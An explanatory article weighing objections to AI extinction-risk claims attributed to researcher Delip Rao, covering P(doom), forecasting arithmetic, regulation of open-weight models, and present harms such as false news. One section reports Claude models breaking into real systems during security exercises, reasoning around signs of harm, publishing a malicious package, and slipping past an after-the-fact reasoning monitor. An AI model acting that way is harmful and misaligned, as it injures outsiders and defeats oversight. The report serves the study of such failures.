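# Delip Rao's criticism of AI doom and existential-risk claims

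## Who Delip Rao is and where the criticism appears

Delip Rao is a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He has also founded companies, written a textbook and run a newsletter, and he comments on AI and AI policy on X as @deliprao. Three objections to talk of AI "doom" are attributed to him. "Doom" is an informal and often hostile word for the expectation that AI will destroy humanity, and a "doomer" is someone who expects this. The idea reached a wide public in 2023. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that an open letter that year asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and that hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.

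Rao argues that talk of human extinction from AI is speculation that nobody can test, and that it serves the ideological and commercial ends of the people who spread it. Rao also argues that it takes attention that should go to practical engineering and to the harm AI systems already do through false information, fraud and discrimination.

It is uncertain whether Rao holds these views, because no post, article or interview has been found in which he makes any of the three objections. They deserve an answer on their merits, but they should not be quoted as his.

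### The vocabulary of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so a critic who finds extinction far-fetched has addressed only part of the claim. The usual reasoning starts from economics. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours writes in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that it expects machines may come to outperform people at many, perhaps all, economically valuable tasks. If AI systems then replace human workers in critical fields, innovation speeds up, society changes very fast, and some of the resulting dangers could be existential.

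P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) means the probability of an event A, but people seldom calculate the number. In Inverted Passion's *Human behavior is an intuition-pump for AI risk*, for example, the founder of the AI laboratory Lossfunk describes reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is its thesis. The founder came away with a p(doom) that was "definitely non-zero" but could not say how far above zero it was. Two people who do give figures may have different catastrophes or dates in mind, which makes their figures hard to compare.

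Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, and a large funder of work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours grew out of it. Critics who call the extinction debate ideological are often referring to this movement and its money.

"AI safety" causes more trouble because people use it in a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, it means research and policy work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes Andrew Critch, a researcher who works on extinction risk, on the origin of the narrow sense. He says that talk of safety became respectable among AI researchers around 2015 and 2016, and that people whose real worry was extinction then used "AI safety" as a euphemism for it. Someone who sneers at "AI safety" in a short post may therefore mean only the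 extinction debate or the whole field, and readers often can't tell which. Much of Rao's own research, on fake speech and on the errors of language models, would count as safety work in the wide sense.

The last term is "open-weight model", a model whose trained parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and modify. The extinction debate becomes a legal question with these models. A developer can shut off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that others have copied, so arguments about catastrophe apply most strongly to open-weight models. Companies that build on them have a lot to lose from legal limits. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of July 24, 2026 that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories say that closed models are not inherently safe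 either, since they can also fail or be breached. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to head off American limits on open weights.

### From spam filters to false citations

Rao lists his own career history on Office Hours, a site that connects people with expert advisers. He studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, then worked at a research centre for language technology at Johns Hopkins University from 2006 to 2011. He left with a master's degree and an unfinished doctorate, which he lists as "ABD" (all but dissertation). From 2011 to 2013 he worked at Twitter on spam, impersonation and phishing. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, calls him the first machine-learning researcher on Twitter's antispam team. In 2014 he spent a year at Amazon working on language understanding for the Echo, its Alexa smart speaker.

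At the end of that year he founded Joostware, a consultancy that built language and vision systems for large companies. He has also vetted the technology of AI start-ups for investors, and he names Andreessen Horowitz and Bloomberg Beta among the clients. This vetting is probably the part of his career that bears most on his criticism, because it involves checking how much of a founder's claim is true, and he likely brings the same habit to larger claims about AI. It also means that investors in the industry have paid him, which matters when the argument turns to other people's commercial motives.

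In 2016 he helped found the Fake News Challenge, a volunteer project on automated fact-checking. From January 2019 to August 2020 he was vice president of research at the AI Foundation, where, according to a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review, he led work on both generating and detecting artificial speech, text and video. He later ran his own small research outfit, Page Street Labs, and says he was also an entrepreneur in residence at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Rao writes in *Hi, I'm Delip Rao* that the textbook covers language processing with PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and has readers in both industry and universities.

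Penn NLP, the University of Pennsylvania's language-processing group, lists Rao as a Ph.D. student, not as faculty or research staff. He works with Chris Callison-Burch, a professor there, and the two also published together in 2008. Callison-Burch's Penn page lists the use of language models to verify scientific claims first among the group's current projects.

A paper from April 2026, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, is a good example of the work. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) to write bibliography entries for 931 scientific papers. Each request gave only the title and the first author or two, as a busy scientist might, and the models could search the web. They got 83.6% of the individual fields right, such as year, venue and page numbers, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.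 Some entries had the wrong author, title and venue together, as if the model had fetched a different paper, while others had a single wrong field.

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower on papers from 2025 and 2026 than on famous papers, and Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memory even when they can search. That is likely, but it may not be the only cause. Search engines have also had the least time to index new papers, and the two researchers attribute one part of the drop to indexing. GPT-5 scored 59.7% on AI papers from 2025 but 34.6% on those from 2026, even though both years fall after its training data ends.

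Their remedy uses a small program called clibib to look up the publisher's record without a language model. The model that drafted the entry then corrects it against that record. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%. When the model searched and revised in a single step, it made correct answers wrong at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 0.8% when the steps were separate.

Rao and Callison-Burch chose to study citations partly because each field has a correct value that anyone can look up, which is rare for the output of a language model. Someone who likes problems with checkable answers might well have little patience for forecasts of extinction, but that is a guess about temperament. Rao's research on false citations doesn't tell us whether he thinks other people should stop working on loss of control.

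### Where Rao writes, and what the posts can prove

Rao's formal publications hardly discuss AI doom. He has written more than thirty papers since 2005, on topics ranging from telling apart people with the same name to detecting fake speech, and none of their titles mentions extinction or existential risk. The newsletter's archive holds a handful of issues, including Rao's *Or What Happens if Attention (and Transformer) Is All We Need?*, and the dated ones run from July 2020 to August 2022. The issues cover language models, hype, and what Rao considers the mistake of comparing these models to the human brain. The essays section of his home page includes a piece that lists ways to come up with AI research ideas.

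Rao's comments on policy appear mostly on X. Digg, which gathers posts and links from other sites, can help readers find them, but a quotation taken from Digg still needs checking against the original post, including its date and whatever it was replying to.

Several people are easy to confuse with Delip Rao, so criticism attributed to him should be checked against the name. Naveen Rao is an entrepreneur who has founded AI hardware and software companies. Subbarao Kambhampati, who posts as @rao2z, is a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a well-known sceptic about language models' reasoning, so his remarks are perhaps the most likely to be misattributed to Delip Rao. Dilip (not Delip) Rao worked at the payments company Ripple. The account @rao_hacker_one does not belong to Delip Rao.

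Even a genuine post by Rao may be weak evidence of what he believes, because his posts are short and often joking. Someone who jokes about doomers may think there is no risk, or may think the risk is real but find the people who talk about it tiresome. In July 2020, as demonstrations of GPT-3, then OpenAI's new language model, spread across Twitter, Rao was one of many researchers who used the words "GPT-3" and "hype" in the same tweet. His opinion of the technology was considerably warmer than that tweet suggested. Within the month, in *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, he explained that he and the others had wanted to contain people's expectations. He wrote that dismissing the model as hype meant ignoring something that looked qualitatively new, and compared doing so to "throwing the champagne with the cork".

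The essay also comes closest to explaining how to read Rao's own posts. He sorts people who talk about a new technology by how much direct experience they have of it and by whether they talk it up or down. At the extremes he puts "engagement seekers", who will attach themselves to any topic and exaggerate in whichever direction draws a response. He tells readers to ignore people who talk a technology down without knowing it. He is more interested in those who know it and still talk it down, though he thinks they can go wrong too. Some have lived through earlier false alarms and now play everything down to protect themselves. Others cannot see what is new because their previous work limits their idea of what is possible. Rao includes himself in this second group, because he took a year or two to see that the field had changed after a deep-learning system won the ImageNet image-recognition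 contest by a wide margin in 2012. He also admits that he had not yet used GPT-3, having held off applying for access to avoid being bound by OpenAI's terms.

A few remarks in the essay come close to the three objections without making them. Rao complains of people who "cluelessly or irresponsibly" amplify GPT-3 with claims of sentience and general intelligence. He expects the spread of machine learning to make work on bias, fairness, transparency and hostile uses more urgent. That is a reason to care about present harms, but he does not weigh them against extinction or other distant dangers. He also calls it an overreach to treat the models as autonomous, but he is describing the state of the art in July 2020, and his judgement cannot be applied to the agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks alone.

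Under Rao's scheme, his doubts about doom would deserve more attention than a bystander's, because he has built language systems for some twenty years. The scheme would also require checking whether he was again judging something new by what came before. It works less well for extinction than it did for GPT-3. In 2020 a person with access to GPT-3 could gain direct experience of it in an afternoon, but nobody has direct experience of an AI system that has permanently escaped human control. Familiarity with current systems helps predict what later ones will do, but how much it helps depends on how similar the later ones are, and the two sides disagree about that.

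## The extinction warnings of 2023 and whether such claims can be tested

The Future of Life Institute published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models.

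The letter does not use the word "extinction". The signatories ask whether people should risk losing control of civilisation to machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also ask about propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph, so a person could sign without expecting anyone to die.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the one-sentence statement on May 30 and gives it in full in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not.

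Neither document contains a probability or a date. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both honestly sign the May statement, so later events can do little to confirm or refute it.

No post or article by Rao about the letter, the statement or P(doom) has turned up. Other people have made the objection. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text for a critic to answer. They have a stake in the matter, since they wrote the essay for the company Mechanize's website and say their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

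### Why a forecast of extinction is hard to score

The objection starts from the lack of precedent. An airline can estimate the risk of a crash by counting past flights and crashes, but humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no similar record for estimating the risk of extinction.

People still estimate the risk, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports several of their figures. It was written after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. According to Axios, researchers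 can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside the laboratories interpret it as they would the failure rate of a plane.

The next step is that the absence of a catastrophe so far fits almost any forecast. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within 75 years and another gives 2%, and that both think the risk is the same every year. If *p* is the 75-year figure, the probability of getting through the first ten years is

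(1 − *p*)^(10/75)

The probability of ten quiet years is about 0.912 under the first forecast and 0.997 under the second. The ratio is 0.914, so ten quiet years barely help to show which forecaster is right. A reader who began by thinking them equally likely to be right would now favour the second by only 52 to 48. Even after 75 quiet years, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the first forecaster had been right, because a 50% forecast also gives a 50% chance of survival.

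Quiet years do count as evidence against forecasts of near-certain doom. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that risk is constant over the same 75 years, the probability of ten quiet years is only 0.49, about half the probability under the 2% forecast.

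Assuming constant risk is a simplification, and it probably makes the test look more informative than it is. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to begin only with systems much more capable than people. On that view, years without a catastrophe before such systems exist are not evidence either way.

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days can check whether it rained on about thirty of them. A P(doom) forecast refers to a single event, and if that event is extinction, nobody will be left to check it. Forecasters can build a record on other questions, but accuracy in predicting elections or chip sales may not carry over to something so different.

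The objection that nobody can score forecasts of extinction is sound, but it applies equally to low estimates, such as 2% or zero. Critics often state it too loosely, confusing "untestable", "untested" and "unlikely". A claim is untestable, or unfalsifiable, if no possible observation could count against it, untested if somebody could check it but nobody has, and unlikely if the evidence gives it a low probability. A critic who says that no evidence can bear on extinction therefore has no grounds for calling it unlikely. The signatories of the pause letter have a similar difficulty, because they wanted developers to show that their systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which nobody could do if the danger were untestable.

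### The premises behind the number

An experiment cannot test whether AI will cause extinction, but evidence can bear on each premise of the argument that it will. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce that argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways this could happen.

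The first premise fails if the science proves too hard, which they call a technical plateau. They doubt this will happen, because more computing power has brought predictable gains and AI systems may eventually improve their successors. Training data could run short, and long-term planning could require new designs, but they think such obstacles matter more over decades than over millennia. They add that superhuman intelligence may not be necessary, since millions of human-level systems controlling weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous enough.

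It also fails if humanity bans the research, a scenario called a cultural plateau. The pause letter was a modest attempt at a ban, but the race between laboratories went on. A lasting ban would require agreement that the danger is real, and it would have to hold even though each laboratory and government gains by continuing. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade people to support a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster turned people against airships, if an AI system had clearly caused it and no small repair would have prevented it.

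The second premise fails if powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity. This is a weak form of alignment, since the systems only need to be indifferent to people, not good. But even an indifferent system needs resources that people also need, and it may resist people's attempts to control it. Developers also have little use for an indifferent system. If they built one that left everyone alone, they would go back to work on a more useful one.

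The remaining possibility is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Human supervisors, off switches and lie detectors for AI all fail sometimes, and over a long enough period small risks add up. The 2% forecaster's yearly risk is only about 0.027%, but over 3,000 years it comes to about 55%. Cappelen and colleagues use a period of "a few thousand years", so their figures cannot be compared directly with Hubinger's, which covers ten years.

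To get a P(doom), they multiply the chances that each of the four safeguards fails, taking each on the assumption that the earlier ones have already failed. They try this for several imaginary people:

| Outlook | Technical plateau saves us | Cultural plateau saves us | Alignment saves us | Oversight saves us | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
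| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each safeguard differ only ninefold. (The paper mistakenly describes this as the gap in their estimated chances of survival, which differ less than threefold.) Much of the public disagreement about P(doom) may therefore come from moderate differences that multiply across safeguards.

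Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the strong optimist is overconfident and that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. They argue that if a plateau of either kind has at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight together must succeed at least 75% of the time to keep the risk below 5%.

The arithmetic is right, but a sceptic can reject the 80%. Anyone who is 96% sure of a plateau gets below 5% without relying on alignment or oversight. The result also depends on how many safeguards the authors count, since a fifth one with an even chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. They acknowledge that there may be other ways to survive but leave that calculation to the reader. Their results come from multiplying guesses and are no better established than those guesses.

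The method is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Someone who expects a technical plateau soon is making a prediction about the next few years, and the evidence so far is against it. Axios reports great leaps within a single year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and use in speeding up AI research. Had progress stalled, the case for doom would have weakened, so the argument as a whole is falsifiable, even though its conclusion cannot be checked in advance.

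Other premises are much less settled. Kraus reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, and finds that their case depends on three open questions, including how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, where small faults can be fatal. They also compare AI training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that does nothing for their survival. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could stop it, test the results and make changes.

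Another question is whether a hostile system would win. A very intelligent system would still need to steal its own weights, get into laboratories and avoid detection, and people could make each step harder. It might also face billions of other AI agents, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another against people. The premise that a hostile system would win is largely untested, and nobody could safely stage the full contest. The third question is what will happen before superhuman AI arrives, including whether public alarm leads to regulation and whether today's models can help make later models safe.

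### Evidence from four cybersecurity incidents

Some evidence on alignment came in September 2026, when Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which Claude had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

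In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and made it clearer that the setting was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic calls one fault biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and the other recklessness, meaning that they were willing to do harm to finish the task.

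These tests could have had the opposite result, and for some models they partly did. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the setting was simulated.

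A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

The incidents are good evidence that training does not yet stop a capable model from harming outsiders in pursuit of a task, but weak evidence about extinction. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The models were also following instructions to attack something, without the safeguards the company puts on its released products. This account comes from the models' developer, although METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate. The incidents fall short of the kind of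 spur to a ban that Cappelen and colleagues describe, because isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented them.

How much such findings reveal about superhuman AI depends on whether capability grows gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system weak enough to test safely is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, much as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus thinks they never make clear why the two regimes should be so sharply divided. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, experiments on today's models cannot settle whether a superhuman system would kill everyone, and the complaint about untestable claims is fair against their version of the argument. If capability grows gradually, each generation of models provides evidence about the next, and a sceptic and a pessimist could agree beforehand on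 which results would change their minds.

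## Warnings from AI companies and the question of motive

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the uses that worried the company, but does not list extinction. OpenAI published a much smaller version for researchers to study, called the decision an experiment, and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also knew that some outside researchers had the skill to rebuild the full model. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of the announcement's seven authors.

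Even by OpenAI's own account, GPT-2 was unreliable. It wrote reasonable text about half the time on popular subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. Howard (2019) wrote a day later, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with disapproval, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be after media attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, was among those who called the episode a fear-mongering publicity stunt.

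### Rao's criticism of OpenAI

In an interview with The Verge that month, Rao agreed that OpenAI had exaggerated the threat (Vincent, 2019). He argued that people who spread false news often copy and paste from other stories, so the quality of the prose is rarely their problem. He added that spammers need more than fluent writing to get past most filters, which also check signals such as the sender's IP address and recent activity. Rao accepted that people could misuse GPT-2 but said the same of every similar model. He complained that the words "too dangerous" had been thrown about "without a lot of thought or experimentation", and that OpenAI had primed the press with its own version of the story.

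Miles Brundage, who worked on the social impact of AI at OpenAI, answered the critics in the same article. He said that OpenAI had consulted outside experts and had meant to warn about a class of increasingly capable text generators. He conceded that OpenAI should have distinguished more clearly between that class and GPT-2, but said people should also distinguish what OpenAI said from what others said about it. He has a point, since the announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous". Brundage also argued that nobody could reverse a full release. The two men were speaking to a reporter, not to each other, and neither changed his position on the main question, with Brundage still thinking the decision broadly right.

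The interview is the closest Rao comes on record to the objection about motives. He accused OpenAI of carelessness and of shaping the news coverage, but did not say that it wanted money or served an ideology. He also complained that OpenAI had not tested its claim of danger, without saying that nobody could test it. Rao had a professional interest in the matter, because he was then working on synthetic media at the AI Foundation.

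OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. A model with 355 million parameters came out in May, and MIT Technology Review (2019) reported in August that OpenAI had released another, half the size of the full model. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that spreading the release over nine months gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the staged release.

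That result is consistent with Rao's criticism but doesn't prove it. For most of those nine months, only OpenAI, its partners and anyone able to rebuild the model had the full version, so the lack of known misuse mainly shows that the smaller versions did little visible harm. People who run propaganda campaigns also try to hide their methods, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The result is stronger evidence against the prediction that GPT-2 would soon flood the internet with lies.

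### Open-weight models and regulatory capture

There is no known record of Rao debating an effective altruist or giving his opinion on open-weight models, licensing or SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The bill is relevant because its opponents accused its supporters of regulatory capture, in which firms shape their own regulation to their advantage.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to make developers of the largest models assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* argues against the bill on the grounds that large developers can afford to comply with such rules and small ones can't. It also objects that the bill would have made developers responsible for harm that other people do with their models. Interconnects would hold them responsible only for known harms native to the model. Brooks (2024), the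 head of public policy at the image-generation company Stability AI, warned that the bill could cripple independent researchers and small businesses that rely on open models.

The bill's terms address some of this. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. It did not create a licensing regime, and its shutdown requirement covered only models that developers controlled. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) adds that Wiener pointed to a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as a concession to open-source developers. These terms would have spared most small companies. But the shutdown requirement did not cover the case that worries many safety researchers most, in which outsiders have already copied a dangerous model.

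*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, published by the technology-industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes one opponent who called the bill "a play for regulatory capture". That theory does not easily explain why OpenAI, one of the large companies that would supposedly have gained, objected that the federal government should handle such risks. The group's list of opponents also includes Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm with money in AI start-ups. Rao has named the firm as a client, but that is not evidence of his opinion of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

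The argument returned in July 2026, this time largely over Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the two rivals were both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Amodei argues, correctly, that developers cannot recall released weights or update their safeguards. But both companies sell access to closed models and would benefit if the government limited free alternatives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who said that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture.

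The other side has money at stake too. NVIDIA, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights, sells chips for running all kinds of models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. OpenAI, which has its own open-weight model, also signed. It told Axios that it wants openness within a national framework but has not explained how that would work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, worries about losing access to Chinese models because researchers can study and modify them freely. He would lose a useful resource if the warnings prevailed, though his interest is not commercial.

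Anthropic has proposed that governments test the most capable models, whether open or closed and wherever they come from, and exempt those made by start-ups and academics. The tests would show whether open models are riskier. The exemption addresses much of the concern about small developers. However, a test of whether safeguards survive tampering would be harder for open-weight models to pass, since anyone can retrain them. The rule could therefore burden Anthropic's open-weight rivals more than Anthropic. Critics could call that regulatory capture, but it could also reflect an accurate finding about which models are dangerous, and nobody can tell which without examining the danger itself.

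The two companies' conduct in Massachusetts also counts against a simple explanation based on regulatory capture. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a state bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and letting the attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions. If strict rules always helped the biggest companies, OpenAI should have wanted the stricter version too.

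A more precise worry is who can change a rule after it passes. In August 2026, the blogger thezvi discussed in *AI #179 Part 2* a federal bill that would require full licensing only for developers with very large revenues and AI budgets. One early analysis found that the bill would not kill open source but that the regulator could move the thresholds. A company with influence over the regulator could then try to get the requirement extended to smaller rivals. SB 1047 was safer in this respect because only the legislature could have changed its $100 million threshold.

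### How much a motive proves

A warning is weaker evidence of danger if the company giving it has a motive to raise alarm. Suppose a company with nothing to gain would warn of a danger 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A listener who started at even odds should be 90% sure of the danger after hearing the warning. Now suppose the company profits from alarm. It would still warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it were not. The listener should then be only 60% sure. If the company would warn just as often without any danger, the listener should return to even odds. Discovering a motive cancels some or all of the warning's support, but it is not evidence of safety.

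Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar reply in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real." They say they and others were giving such warnings years before today's AI companies existed, with no corporate incentive. They told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and they advised Amodei against scaling up AI systems before he joined OpenAI.

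They agree that the heads of AI companies deserve some cynicism. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he left that threat out and listed others, such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. This shows inconsistency, but it doesn't fit well with the charge that he uses extinction to frighten lawmakers into shutting out competitors, because Congress was the obvious place to raise it. A critic could still say that Altman tells investors and lawmakers different things.

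Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the logic, but people without the technical background will find it hard to follow their advice to judge the arguments and ignore the speakers. They do not quite follow it themselves, since on the same page they cite a Nobel laureate, hundreds of nervous researchers, and Lina Khan, who as chair of the Federal Trade Commission guessed at a 15% chance that AI will kill everyone. When a case rests partly on who believes it, readers can fairly ask how those people came to believe it.

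The ideological charge is stronger than the commercial one on this point. Effective altruists fund much of the work on AI risk, and people who already take the risk seriously are more likely to apply for their money. A count of worried researchers in that field therefore partly measures who chose to enter it. Selection has the opposite effect at AI laboratories, since someone who thinks a laboratory may destroy the world is less likely to take a job there. Neither effect is much evidence for or against a particular experiment or a step in an argument, which other people can check whatever its author believes.

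Some warnings are hard to explain as attempts to gain profit or publicity. Vincent notes that Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, decided in November 2018 to keep its research private by default, which is unlikely to attract attention. In September, Fortune (2026) reported the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had done research for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He may have had his own motives, but he was probably not trying to sell Anthropic's products.

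### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview, citing a large improvement in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Rao's 2019 argument was about spam and false news, but the question behind it also applies here: what is stopping attackers now, and would the model remove that obstacle?

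Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Better exploits are dangerous even without better searching, because many computers run software with publicly known, unfixed flaws. The case for caution was therefore stronger than it had been for GPT-2, whose fluent prose gave most spammers and propagandists little they didn't already have. It was also easier to check, because testing can show whether an exploit works, while the effect of a fake article on its readers is hard to measure.

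Delay was also more useful in 2026. OpenAI had called its decision "responsible disclosure", a term that *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) traces to computer security. There, people who discover a flaw tell the software's maker before the public, so that the maker has time to repair it. GPT-2 had no equivalent of a repair. In its report, OpenAI could hope at most that the public would learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more". The organisations in Project Glasswing could use the delay to fix their software.

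Critics of OpenAI also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. The researcher Aaron Gokaslan pointed out that security delays often last only about a month, whereas OpenAI took nine. Anthropic was quicker, launching Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9, 2026, about two months after the restriction. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could also move faster because it kept control of the model's weights.

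The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, argues that open-source maintainers outside restricted-access programs cannot find all the bugs they otherwise could, while determined attackers get hold of the best models or train open-weight ones for the purpose. He wants an international body to judge whether models are safe enough, because he thinks no company should decide that alone. Anthropic had a commercial interest in convincing people that Mythos was exceptionally powerful, so Epoch's review is more credible than the company's own word. But Epoch had only public evidence, and Anthropic had decided how much of its own testing to publish.

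## False news and synthetic media: the present harms Rao worked on

No known text by Rao ranks the problems of AI by importance. He comes closest in his GPT-3 essay, where he says that work on bias, transparency and hostile uses would become more urgent. He also advises using such models with a human checking the output, and says it would be "just as silly" to reject them for making errors as to treat them as autonomous. He suggests a business in which people and GPT-3 together label data for training simpler models.

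Later issues of his newsletter cover topical disputes. Its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, *AI Research & Strategy*, lists posts on the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and on a Google engineer arrested for leaking AI secrets. In another post Rao jokes that academic AI Twitter is showing two films at once, "AI vs. Humans" and "Human-on-Human violence", but it is unclear from the joke which conflict he takes more seriously. The projects he chose are better evidence of his priorities, and several concern false information.

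### The Fake News Challenge

Rao organised the Fake News Challenge with Dean Pomerleau, and its first round ran from December 1, 2016 to June 2, 2017. According to Cisco Talos, the security group whose team won, the organisers wanted to encourage tools that help human fact-checkers spot hoaxes. They did not ask computers to decide what was true. They began with stance detection, or working out what position an article takes on a claim. Fact-checkers find it useful to see what other news organisations have reported about a claim, and a program can do part of that work (MediaShift, 2017).

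Stance detection cannot replace fact-checkers, because articles can agree on a story that is false. Rao told The Verge in 2019 that people who spread false news often copy and paste it. Twenty copies of one false story would all agree with its headline, and a person would still have to notice that they came from a single source.

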